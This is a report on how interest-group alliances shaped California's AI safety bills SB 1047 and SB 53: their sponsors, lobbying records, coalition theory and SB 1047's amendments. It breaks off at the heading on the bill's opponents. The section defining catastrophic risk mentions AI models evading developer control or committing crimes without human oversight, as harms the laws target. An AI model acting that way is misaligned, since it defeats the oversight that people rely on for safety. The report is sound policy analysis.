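# Unlikely alliances in AI policy and their effect on safety rules

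## The groups, the rules they dispute and the records they leave

In the United States, artificial intelligence (AI) safety laws pass or fail through alliances. Labor unions, parents' organizations, software firms and chambers of commerce all take sides when a legislator proposes to make AI companies guard against disasters. Most have other concerns, such as wages, children or market share. Some side with people who fear that AI could kill a great many humans, and others with the companies building it. The bargains among these groups decide much of what the law requires.

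Much of the evidence comes from two bills by the California state senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047, in 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, a narrower bill that relies mostly on disclosure, became law in 2025. California matters more than its size would suggest because several of the leading AI companies have their headquarters there and its legislative committees publish the names of a bill's supporters and opponents.

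### The groups

Safety advocates want binding duties on AI developers before a catastrophe happens. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit, co-sponsored SB 1047. (In California, a sponsor is an outside organization that promotes a bill alongside the legislator who introduces it.) Encode, which began as a youth movement called Encode Justice, co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, and the Secure AI Project also co-sponsored SB 53. Their argument starts from the risk that AI could cause human extinction. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) reproduces a letter in which the Center for AI Safety cited a 2023 statement by hundreds of experts who ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

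Economic Security California Action also co-sponsored both bills. In its letter on SB 1047, which focused on monopoly, the group complained that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control access to cloud computing and large models, and can favor some customers over others. It wanted transparent prices and a ban on price discrimination. The April 2024 text contained both, so the country's best-known AI safety bill included an antimonopoly clause from early on.

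Unions want to protect jobs and pay, and to have a say in how employers use AI. SEIU California, the state council of the Service Employees International Union, and the California Federation of Labor Unions backed SB 53, which also plans a public computing cluster called CalCompute. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), labor organizations get three of the 14 seats on the body designing the cluster, and that body must consider how to give existing public employees priority for the work.

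Child-safety groups want technology companies to stop harming minors. Common Sense Media, which rates media for parents, and Mothers Against Media Addiction also supported SB 53, although the bill has no provision about children.

Copyright holders want companies to ask permission and pay before they train AI on books, songs, films and news. The Authors Guild speaks for writers and the Recording Industry Association of America for record labels. Open-source advocates want developers to stay free to publish AI models that anyone may study and change. Prominent advocates include Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. None of these four organizations is on the printed list of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for SB 1047 in June 2024 or for SB 53 in September 2025. The open-source argument still appeared in the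 committee's 2024 analysis of SB 1047, which described one requirement as a source of "constant consternation" to open-source developers and quoted the California Chamber of Commerce to explain why.

The leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, mostly want a single national rulebook and protection for their trade secrets. They disagree about what to do in the meantime. Anthropic supported the state bill SB 53, arguing that it would hold competitors to practices Anthropic already followed. OpenAI opposed the bill and asked for national policy instead, according to *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, an article from the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters.

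Trade associations lobby for many companies at once. TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association represent technology firms, and the California Chamber of Commerce represents business in general. They regularly complain that state laws will add up to a "patchwork" of inconsistent rules. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, told legislators that SB 1047 would entrench the largest AI developers. Economic Security California Action argued the opposite and supported the bill as a check on those companies. Investors worry about costs to the startups they own. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is the best-known investor opposing state AI rules, but two small funds, Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures, supported SB 1047.

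Populist conservatives distrust large technology companies and want states to keep the power to regulate them, often for the sake of families or workers. The most prominent are Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The group matters mainly in Washington. Its closest counterpart on the SB 53 list is the Parents Television and Media Council, which the conservative activist Brent Bozell founded.

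### What they argue about

In this report, a safety rule is a legal duty meant to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. It may require a company to assess risks, submit to an outside audit, report incidents, protect whistleblowers or keep the ability to shut a model down. "Severe" roughly follows SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, which is one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A law that stops chatbots from flirting with teenagers is a safety law in the ordinary sense, but it falls outside this definition.

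Such rules usually apply to frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Because a statute needs a more precise test, legislators have used the amount of computation that goes into training. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 1047 used the same computing threshold and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

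The test is crude. Committee staff listed R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an example of a frontier model, but DeepSeek's published training figures imply that it used far fewer than 10^26 operations. Trade associations used DeepSeek to argue that the law should regulate models according to their risk, regardless of the developer's size. This is a reasonable criticism of the revenue threshold, but it also supports regulating more companies, even though these associations were asking for lighter regulation.

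Several other disputes run into safety rules without being about them.

One dispute concerns open weights. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A developer that publishes them lets anyone run or modify the model, and cannot take it back. People often call such a model "open source", though strictly that term implies openness about more than the weights. Assembly staff described a trade-off in which outside experts can examine an open model, but anyone with bad intentions can alter it. A safety rule can affect publication without mentioning it. SB 1047 required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which they cannot do to a copy on a stranger's computer. Amendments in June 2024 therefore applied this duty to modified copies only if the developer controls them.

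Liability is the legal responsibility to pay for harm. California law already holds people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill", so the dispute is over how far responsibility extends from the user of an AI system back to its developer. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote of SB 1047 that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm". Liability differs from a safety rule because it applies after the damage and prescribes no particular precaution, but a court case can involve both. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have drafted instructions for jurors to consider whether a developer's safety protocol was worse than, equal to or better than those of comparable developers. A document the developer wrote for a regulator would then have become evidence for a plaintiff.

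The dispute over training data is mainly about permission and money. But copyright holders need a company to disclose what it trained on before they can find out whether it used their work, and another California bill of 2024, AB 2013, required developers to post documentation about their training data. The companies that must publish safety plans are also subject to this requirement, and they can object to both on trade secret grounds. Training data also affects safety. Researchers cited by Assembly staff in the SB 53 analysis recommended keeping harmful material out of it, as one defense against people who want a chatbot's help in making a pathogen. Biosecurity experts could therefore want the same disclosure as copyright holders, though for different reasons.

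Preemption means that a higher level of government overrides a lower one. California's SB 53 does this to the state's cities and counties by barring them from regulating frontier models. Congress could do the same to California, either through floor preemption, which sets a national minimum and leaves stricter state laws in force, or through a moratorium, which here means a ban for a fixed number of years on making or enforcing state AI laws. Although preemption is not itself a safety rule, one sentence of it in a federal bill can void every state's safety rules, along with whatever unions, parents and artists have won in the same legislatures, so all of these groups have a reason to read the same bill.

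### California's lists and letters

Before a California committee hears a bill, the committee's staff write an analysis that "sometimes identifies major interest groups in support or opposition", according to the California Legislative Counsel. The names come from position letters that organizations submit. In 2024 the Assembly privacy committee sorted them under four labels: "support", "oppose", "support if amended" and "oppose unless amended". "Oppose unless amended" means that the group will drop its opposition if the bill's author makes certain changes, and "support if amended" means that it will support the bill if they are made. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, chose "support if amended" for SB 1047.

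A group that takes a conditional position on a bill is opening a negotiation, but the label doesn't show how much the group wants changed. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association all took the position "oppose unless amended" on SB 53. In a joint letter, they asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, which is a modest request. They also asked the legislature to rethink which developers the bill should cover and to leave whistleblower law alone, which comes close to asking for a different bill.

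Committees sort the letters differently. The California Senate's *Letters of Support and Opposition*, one committee's instructions, rules out listing any conditional letter. Another committee's rules for 2019–20, in the California Senate's *Position Letters*, counted "oppose unless amended" as opposition but "support if amended" as no position. The September 2025 list for SB 53 has five opponents and four groups under "oppose unless amended". It would have nine opponents under the 2019–20 rules. Under the stricter rules it would have five, and would leave out the three associations whose objections fill the analysis.

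Counting names is a poor way to measure strength for other reasons too. The SB 53 support list includes Encode three times, as "Encode", "Encode AI Corporation" and "Encode Justice". A single university laboratory counts as one name, as does the state's whole federation of unions. The 2024 opponents of SB 1047 included the Flasher Barricade Association and the California Land Title Association, though frontier AI was probably not a priority for either. Trade associations often gather such names on joint letters, which take almost no effort to sign.

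Each list also shows positions at only one point in time. When SB 53 was before the Senate Judiciary Committee earlier in 2025, staff recorded that "No timely opposition was received". By July, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that two groups opposed it outright and a coalition of business groups opposed it conditionally. In September the same staff warned that some groups might not have had time to react to amendments from the week before. The California Assembly's *Position Letters* rules make each group responsible for updating its own position, so a group that loses interest may stay on the list. A group can also have a position without being listed. OpenAI opposed SB 53, according to CalMatters, but is on neither side of the September list. Trade associations may have spoken for it.

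The letters themselves contain the reasons, but they are hard to get. CalMatters (2026) reported that although they are public records, the legislature keeps them on an internal portal and releases them on request, bill by bill, for more than 2,000 bills a year. Most readers rely on staff summaries, and one former senator, Jerry Hill, complained that some staff slanted their summaries. Two bills to put the letters online stalled in 2026. CalMatters (2026) asked the Assembly for the letters it had received between January 1 and February 10 of that year and received them in May, after many of the bills had changed, advanced or died.

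Sign-on letters are easier to find, because the organizers want people to read them. On August 7, 2025, Encode (2025) and other organizations wrote jointly to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee in support of SB 53 "as amended on July 17th". A letter like this shows what all the signers could agree on, but not who drafted it or what any signer would have given up. By the September hearing, SB 53 no longer required independent audits, and the August signatures don't show what the signers thought about that change.

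### Federal lobbying and election filings

The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists to file a report every quarter. The Office of the Clerk of the House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) says the filer must give the general subject, the specific issues with any bill numbers, the chambers and agencies it contacted, and the names of its lobbyists. The filer does not have to disclose which side it took or break down the money by bill. It gives one estimate for the whole quarter, to the nearest $10,000.

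The US Chamber of Commerce's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026 is a typical filing. Under the automotive heading, it lists eight lobbyists and two bills on self-driving vehicles, the AMERICA DRIVES Act and the SELF DRIVE Act, but not whether the Chamber supported either bill.

Adding up all the lobbying filings counts some dollars twice, because a company's figure includes the fees it pays to lobbying firms, which report the same money as income, and the part of its trade-association dues that goes to lobbying. The filings also omit some spending. An organization with its own lobbyists doesn't have to register if it spends no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, and filers who use the act's own accounting method leave out the cost of placing advertisements that urge voters to contact Congress. Filers who instead use definitions from tax law must include state and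 grassroots lobbying, so two companies' figures may measure different things.

Researchers who want to isolate AI lobbying have to search the text of the filings. *Generative Influence* (2026), by the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, counted a lobbyist as working on AI if a filing mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centers or a few related terms. This is a sensible way to measure the industry's reach, but it groups people lobbying about a data center's power supply with people lobbying about extinction. The filer's own words may not help much in telling them apart. In the U.S. Senate database, the general description of Encode's lobbying is "commonsense, bipartisan artificial intelligence policy", a phrase that nearly every group in these disputes would accept.

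Within those limits, the reports seem fairly accurate. GAO, the audit office of Congress, estimated that 94 percent of lobbyists who filed quarterly reports from mid-2024 to mid-2025 could document their income and expenses. Of those who reported lobbying the Senate, 84 percent could document it.

Election spending is reported separately, to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The main vehicle in AI politics is the super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. A super PAC must report which candidate each advertisement supports or opposes, but no form connects the spending to a bill, and the advertisements don't have to mention AI even if AI companies paid for all of them. It must also name its larger donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret, and money that comes in during the last weeks of a campaign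 becomes public only after the vote. For contributions to candidates themselves, the FEC also requires a special report when a registered lobbyist collects more than $24,000 from other people for a campaign (the 2026 threshold).

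## Why groups with different aims join forces, and when it works

A bill's support list shows which groups wanted it but not why, and two academic theories explain their reasons differently. The economist Bruce Yandle looked at what each group would gain from a rule, while the political scientist Paul Sabatier looked at what each group's members believe.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Yandle began reviewing proposed regulations for the federal government in 1976. Some companies turned out to be afraid of losing costly rules, although economists like him had assumed that companies wanted relief from them. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked them because they removed legal competition for one day a week.

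In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that a lasting regulation needs both groups. Baptists give politicians a respectable public reason to vote for it. Bootleggers give politicians money from the profits they expect the rule to bring. Once a Sunday closing law has passed, the Baptists watch for bars that open anyway, so the bootleggers get free enforcement. The officials in charge are also content because the law is easy to administer.

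The Baptists and the bootleggers don't need to meet for this to work, because each group separately asks the same legislator for the same law. The Baptists may not know that the bootleggers are on their side, and would probably be appalled to find out. So a company with money at stake can support a safety bill without having struck a deal with safety advocates.

The details of the rule tend to favor the side with money at stake. Baptists might be happy with a ban on Sunday drinking, but bootleggers want a ban on Sunday sales by legal shops, because a drinking ban would affect their own customers. A group that cares about the principle may accept either version, but a group whose income depends on the wording has good reason to pay someone to read every draft.

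Yandle's best example is the 1977 changes to the Clean Air Act. Congress required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive devices that clean smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulfur coal. Power companies therefore had less reason to buy cleaner coal from western states, and eastern producers of high-sulfur coal kept their market. Most environmental groups celebrated along with the eastern producers. A simple limit on emissions would have let each plant choose the cheapest way to comply, but it would not have protected eastern coal. Yandle treats rules that prescribe a technology, or that are stricter for newcomers than for existing firms, as signs that bootleggers are involved.

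Critics often accuse leading AI companies of bootlegging, meaning that they seek safety rules that protect them from competitors. Anthropic argued for SB 53 on the grounds that it would hold competitors to practices Anthropic already followed. This argument is consistent with bootlegging, but also with a sincere belief that those practices are necessary.

The weakness of the bootleggers and Baptists theory is that it is too easy to apply. Nearly every rule makes somebody richer, so finding a beneficiary afterwards proves little. Yandle wrote in 1999 that once people have heard the theory, bootleggers and Baptists seem to be "everywhere". When the government restricted logging to protect the northern spotted owl, lumber prices rose and the timber company Weyerhaeuser earned 81 percent more in one quarter than a year earlier. Yandle's account shows that the company profited, but not that it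 brought about the restrictions, which protected the owls either way. To show that a bootlegger has damaged a safety rule, a critic would need evidence that the company changed the text and that the new text protects people less well.

Companies can also make the moral argument themselves. In 1998, corn growers who wanted to keep a subsidy for ethanol, a fuel made from corn, presented it as a remedy for global warming. *Bootleggers & Baptists: The Experience of Another Regulatory Economist* (2018) applies the theory to its author's own years in government and concludes that the winning moral arguments vary dramatically from one administration to the next.

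### Alliances of people who agree

Sabatier introduced the advocacy coalition framework in the late 1980s and developed it with Hank Jenkins-Smith. The framework divides beliefs into three layers. The deepest are general values, such as how much a person cares about liberty or equality. Above them are "policy core" beliefs about a particular field, including how serious its main problem is and whether government or the market should deal with it. The top layer covers practical matters, such as which agency should be in charge or where to set a threshold.

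In this framework, an alliance consists of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their work, often for a decade or more. Members include officials, researchers and journalists as well as lobbyists. They will compromise on practical details to get a bill passed, but they rarely give up a core belief, and usually only after an outside shock or years of accumulating evidence. Sabatier also thought that opponents tend to see each other as more powerful and more malicious than they are, which makes it harder for rival alliances to reach deals.

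Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, two of the sponsors of SB 1047, fit this description well because they agree about both the danger and the need for government to act. The framework is less useful for explaining why Economic Security California Action, whose main concern was monopoly, sponsored the same bill. Yandle's theory better explains that kind of alliance, although the group was motivated by principle rather than profit.

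The two theories also predict different responses when a bill changes. A group that joined for one clause should leave if that clause is removed, while a group that shares the sponsors' view of the problem should stay, even if it objects to the change.

Alliances on bills seem to be looser than alliances in elections. *Interest Groups and Strange Bedfellows* (2009), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, describes research by Matt Grossmann and Casey Dominguez on ties among interest groups. The groups' election endorsements and donations split them into two camps that resembled the two parties, but their alliances on legislation did not follow the same lines. Groups have to choose a side in an election, but they can support the same bill for unrelated reasons. Campaign money is therefore a poor guide to which groups will work together on an AI bill.

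### Evidence on whether diverse alliances win

An alliance of unlike groups appeals to politicians because it suggests that a proposal has support from many parts of society. It also takes work to maintain, since the members have to find a position they can all accept, and each may have to explain to its own supporters why it is working with the others. Political scientists have tried to find out whether such alliances are worth the effort, though none of the four studies below is about AI and each measures a different kind of success.

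In *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), a study of lobbying before the American welfare reform of 1996, Robin Phinney argues that groups representing poor people made up for their lack of money by working with groups unlike themselves. They pooled different kinds of resources, used the alliances to pass information to legislators, and chose their partners issue by issue. One fight was over the "family cap", a proposal to refuse extra benefits to mothers who had another child while on welfare. Advocates for the poor opposed it because it would take money from children, and opponents of abortion because it might lead to more abortions. The Senate took it out of its bill in 1995, and the final law left the choice to the states. A case study like Phinney's can trace how groups came together and what they did, but it can't show what Congress would have done without them or estimate how much an alliance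 helps.

*Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz, 2017), a dissertation whose chapter on lobbying became a journal article in 2020, estimates how the range of interests for and against a bill relates to whether a congressional committee takes it up. A committee counts as taking up a bill if it holds a session to amend it or sends it to the full chamber. Lorenz used 4,757 bills from 2005 to 2014 for which the nonprofit Maplight had recorded interest groups' public positions. For each bill, Lorenz counted the different industries and causes among the supporters and subtracted the number among the opponents, so three drug companies count as one interest, while an insurer, a doctors' association and a patients' group count as three.

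Bills backed by a wider range of interests were more likely to get committee attention. Moving from one standard deviation below average diversity to one above, a difference of about 18 interests, raised the predicted chance by 9.3 percentage points. That is roughly half a point for each added interest if the number of organizations stayed the same. An equivalent increase in the number of organizations, without adding new interests, went with a fall of 10.8 points. Campaign contributions from the industries on each side made almost no difference.

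Half a point is a small advantage, but committees took up only about 7 percent of all bills in those years, so sponsors have reason to want it. Diversity may not have caused the attention, though. A sensible, popular proposal may attract many kinds of supporters and also interest the committee's chair, who decides what it will consider. Groups may also join a bill because they expect it to move. Lorenz adjusted for the sponsor's party, the number of cosponsors and the total number of groups lobbying, but had no good measure of how uncertain people were about a bill's effects. Phinney had found that such uncertainty makes diverse alliances more likely. Committee attention also doesn't mean that a bill becomes law.

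Lorenz also compared two Republican bills from 2017 in *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, an article for the website LegBranch. The bill to replace the Affordable Care Act failed, and its opponents were much more diverse than its supporters. That year's tax cut passed even though its opponents outnumbered its supporters, who were more diverse. The comparison illustrates the idea but can't test it, because the bills differed in many other ways.

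*When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) came closer to measuring whether lobbyists get the government to adopt their position. It studied 122 alliances on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. More diverse alliances were significantly more successful on issues that drew a lot of lobbying, but less successful than alliances of similar groups on issues that drew little. Junk's explanation is that politicians worry more about making a decision without broad support when many groups are watching, and that competition gives an alliance's members a stronger reason to overcome their differences.

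If the same is true of American AI law, a broad alliance should help a famous bill like SB 1047 but be a burden in a fight over a technical amendment that few people have noticed. This is a guess based on European evidence, and some alliances in Junk's data may have got their way because the government already agreed with them.

Alliances matter in agencies as well as legislatures, because agencies write the detailed rules that put many American laws into effect. An agency publishes a draft, invites comments and then issues a final version. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, examined comments that several organizations had signed together on nearly 350 draft rules from 2005 to 2015. Dwidar measured influence by using plagiarism-detection software to find phrases that appeared in both the comment and the final rule. Alliances of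 different types of organization, such as a company and an advocacy group, had more influence on the text, but alliances of Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning groups did not.

Matching phrases don't prove that the agency took its wording from the comment, since both might have copied the draft. In the Niskanen Center's podcast interview *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), Dwidar described removing quotations of the draft from one year's comments and getting nearly the same scores. Even so, an agency may have planned a change before anyone asked for it, and the method misses an alliance that keeps a sentence out of a rule.

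Dwidar also said in the interview that alliances had more influence on rules that attracted less attention. This looks like the opposite of Junk's result, but it concerns alliances in general, not the extra benefit of diversity. The finding on party is more relevant to AI, where journalists tend to be impressed when left-wing unions and right-wing populists oppose the same thing. Agency staff apparently were not impressed by such alliances, but elected politicians might be, because they have to worry about attacks from both sides.

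### Why blocking is easier than enacting

Groups in an enacting alliance, who want to pass a particular rule, have to agree on its text, while groups in a blocking alliance only have to agree that the proposal should fail. A software developer who thinks a safety bill goes too far can work against it alongside a campaigner who thinks it is too weak, without having to discuss what should replace it.

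Opponents also get more chances. A California bill has to pass at least one committee and a floor vote in each chamber, and then get past the governor. Suppose it has an 80 percent chance at each of these five stages, independent of the others. Its chance of becoming law is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent, so opponents would stop about two bills in three. A bill's odds are worse in Congress, because most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate.

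Very few federal AI bills pass. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) searched the official records of the Congresses since 2015 and found 558 bills with AI-related titles, of which 14 (2.5 percent) had become law. The title search misses AI provisions inside larger bills. Blocking alliances also don't explain every failure, since many bills die because nobody pushes them. But a group that wants no law gets the same result whether a bill is neglected or voted down.

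Bills with diverse support had a bigger advantage when different parties controlled Congress and the White House. Lorenz had instead expected groups to focus on protecting existing law in those periods, since that is easier when all bills are harder to pass. Lorenz's explanation for the result is that committee chairs need to know which bills have a realistic chance, and a wide range of supporters is one of the few early signs.

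Whoever prefers the existing law has the advantage, and that is not always the industry. Safety advocates were on the blocking side in 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. The advantage is smaller in countries like Britain, where a government with a secure majority in the House of Commons can usually pass a bill over the objections of outside groups.

### How an added clause can lose votes

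Sponsors who are short of votes often look for another ally. The following example is invented, but it shows how this can go wrong.

Suppose a bill to make the largest AI developers submit to outside safety audits has 47 votes in a 100-member legislature and needs 51. A union offers to bring six more votes if the sponsors add a clause requiring every employer to give workers 90 days' notice before replacing them with AI. That would make 53, so the sponsors agree.

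The sponsors counted the votes that the new clause would bring in but forgot to consider who else it would affect. Hospitals and retailers had ignored the bill because they don't train AI models, but they employ a lot of people, and the clause applies to them. They start calling legislators, and nine of the original 47 supporters change sides. The bill now has 47 + 6 − 9 = 44 votes, three fewer than before the union joined.

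A narrower clause might have worked. If the duty to give notice had applied only to the AI developers, the hospitals and retailers would have had no reason to get involved. The union would have been less pleased and might have brought only four members, but 47 + 4 is 51, which is enough. However, most of the workers the union wanted to protect would have gained nothing.

The bill's majority of one makes it easy to attack. Suppose a trade association for AI developers offers to support a separate bill containing the same 90-day notice if the union drops its support for audits. The union accepts, its four members go with it, and the audit bill is back to 47 votes. The developers accept the notice requirement, which they can tolerate, and avoid the audits they feared. This may be a good deal for the union, which gets what it asked for without depending on a bill that could still fail, but the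 safety advocates get nothing.

An opponent can most easily draw an ally away from a coalition when the ally's demand makes sense as a separate law and would burden the opponent less than the rest of the bill. It also helps if the ally doesn't care much about the rest. Yandle's bootleggers are easy to win over for that reason, while people who share what Sabatier calls policy core beliefs are much harder to win over with a concession on a detail. California's committee lists can help an opponent choose whom to approach, since the label "support if amended" publicly shows that a group's support depends on changes to the bill.

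Allies can promise not to settle separately, but such promises are hard to enforce. They can also insist on keeping all their demands in one bill, which then faces the opponents of every demand.

The sponsors of a safety rule can use the same method against an alliance that is trying to block it. If startups are among the loudest opponents, exempting small developers may be enough to end their opposition. But the exemption also leaves the public without the rule's protection if an exempt developer builds a dangerous model.

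## California's SB 1047: a broad alliance that lost

Senator Wiener limited SB 1047 to the most expensive AI models, which left out small developers. Startups and their investors fought the bill anyway. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, complaining that it ignored smaller models. By then its supporters included Hollywood actors, a large union, a parents' group, Elon Musk and more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies. Most of those companies opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and eight other Democrats in Congress.

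### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models above the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. It also covered new models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. In June 2024, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the 10^26-operation threshold, so the bill was mostly about models that nobody had built yet.

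The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by a model acting with little human oversight also counted if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

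Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests and precautions, and when the developer would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish the protocol but could redact trade secrets and anything that might endanger the public. The state attorney general could ask for the full text.

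Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. The developer would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights.

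The bill let each company choose its own tests. Most of the bill's duties resembled what several leading developers already claimed to do, but the ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model would have given the state legal grounds to stop a company even if it had followed its own protocol.

The bill would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported a dangerous model to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to apply and the company had broken no law. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model would have had to check who their customers were.

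The bill also included plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported SB 1047, published an account of the campaign based on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters. According to this account, Economic Security California Action came up with CalCompute, and the final bill combined what that group wanted with what the safety advocates wanted. The legislature promised no money for the cluster, and the CalCompute provisions would take effect only if a later budget funded them.

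### Who gained from the amendments

In April 2024, the bill also covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations, according to Senate Judiciary Committee staff. By June, amendments had removed that test and added the $100 million minimum. This helped startups, because building a cheap but powerful model would no longer bring them under the bill. But the removed test would have covered some of the smaller models that Newsom later criticized the bill for missing.

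The June amendments helped safety advocates more. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, had asked for mandatory outside audits. The Assembly privacy committee added them, starting in 2028, and the final text moved the start date up to 2026.

The committee also removed an exemption for developers who could show, before training a model, that it would not have dangerous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that nobody could show this without training the model first. Removing the exemption resolved that complaint in a way the Chamber would not have liked, because every developer of a covered model now had to write a protocol and assess the risks. Open-source developers got the narrower shutdown duty and a seat on the Board of Frontier Models, a new body that would oversee the state's work on the bill.

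On July 23, Anthropic (2024) asked for much larger changes. The company argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so instead of prescribing them, the state should make developers publish a protocol and tell the truth about it. The state should also hold developers partly responsible if a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic said that a laptop's maker could not prevent a terrorist from using it to plan an attack, but an AI developer may be able to train a model to refuse to help.

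The Assembly Appropriations Committee adopted some of Anthropic's requests in August. The final text treated the main ones as follows.

| Anthropic's request | Final bill | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| No penalties before harm, except for a missing or false protocol or an imminent catastrophe | Penalties only after harm or in an imminent threat, but court orders without either | Developers |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a planned state regulator | Abolished, though another agency took over some of its powers | Developers |
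| Drop the rule requiring uniform prices | Dropped | Cloud companies and large developers |
| Judge a developer's care partly by the quality of its protocol | Adopted | Developers with thorough protocols |
| Ignore fine-tuning that costs less than $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million minimum adopted | Startups that adapt other companies' models |
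| Drop the checks on cloud customers | Kept | Safety advocates |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours kept | The attorney general |
| Protect only direct employees who report problems with the protocol | Broad protection kept | Employees and contractors |

The change in when the state could sue was only partly a retreat. Under the April and June versions, the attorney general could ask a court to stop a company or order a model's deletion only after harm or in the face of an imminent threat. Committee staff described no such limit on civil penalties, so a company could have faced one without hurting anyone. These penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

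The final bill nearly reversed this. Penalties now applied only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, and the percentages were based only on the cost of computing power. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. But the attorney general could still seek a court order before any harm occurred. This was the state's most important power for preventing a catastrophe, though it depended on officials noticing the danger in time.

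Economic Security California Action lost its antimonopoly clause, which regulated pricing. The clause was unrelated to catastrophic risk, as Anthropic said, but it would also have applied to Anthropic, which sells access to its models. The group remained a sponsor, and it still had a reason to do so because CalCompute was still in the bill.

### Anthropic's position

Anthropic neither opposed the final bill nor quite endorsed it. In its July letter, labeled "support if amended", the company promised its support if the legislature made all the requested changes, but it made no promise if legislators adopted only some of them.

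On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new version's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". The company thought the burden on firms like itself was probably manageable. It worried that auditors might have to judge compliance with vague duties, and that the attorney general might overreach by seeking court orders before any harm had occurred. The letter did not ask Newsom to sign.

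Astral Codex Ten counted Anthropic's letter as support for SB 1047, which goes further than the letter did. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, it criticized the 2024 bill's "prescriptive technical mandates."

### The supporters

The safety advocates' strongest academic support came from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers. In their *Letter to CA state leadership*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". They stressed that it would not create a licensing system or require developers to get a government agency's permission to train a model.

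The April list of supporters included one labor organization, a council of ironworkers' unions. By June the council was no longer listed, but SEIU California was. SAG-AFTRA, which represents film and television performers, joined late in the campaign, mostly because its members were worried about AI. The National Organization for Women also asked Newsom to sign the bill, as did ParentsTogether Action (2024), a parents' group that compared AI with social media and gun violence, issues on which it said parents were "always playing catch up".

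On August 26, two days before the Assembly voted, Musk called the bill "a tough call" but supported it, the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED reported. His AI company, xAI, would have had to comply. Dan Hendrycks, who led the Center for AI Safety, also advised xAI on safety, and Astral Codex Ten suggested that this connection helped win Musk's endorsement.

AI company employees were perhaps the most surprising supporters. On September 9, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign the bill. They warned that the most powerful models might soon give more people access to biological weapons and help attackers damage critical infrastructure, and argued that companies could feasibly test for these dangers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so some signers were publicly disagreeing with their own employers. But the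 signers were a small share of those companies' workforces, and the letter doesn't show what the others thought.

### The opponents

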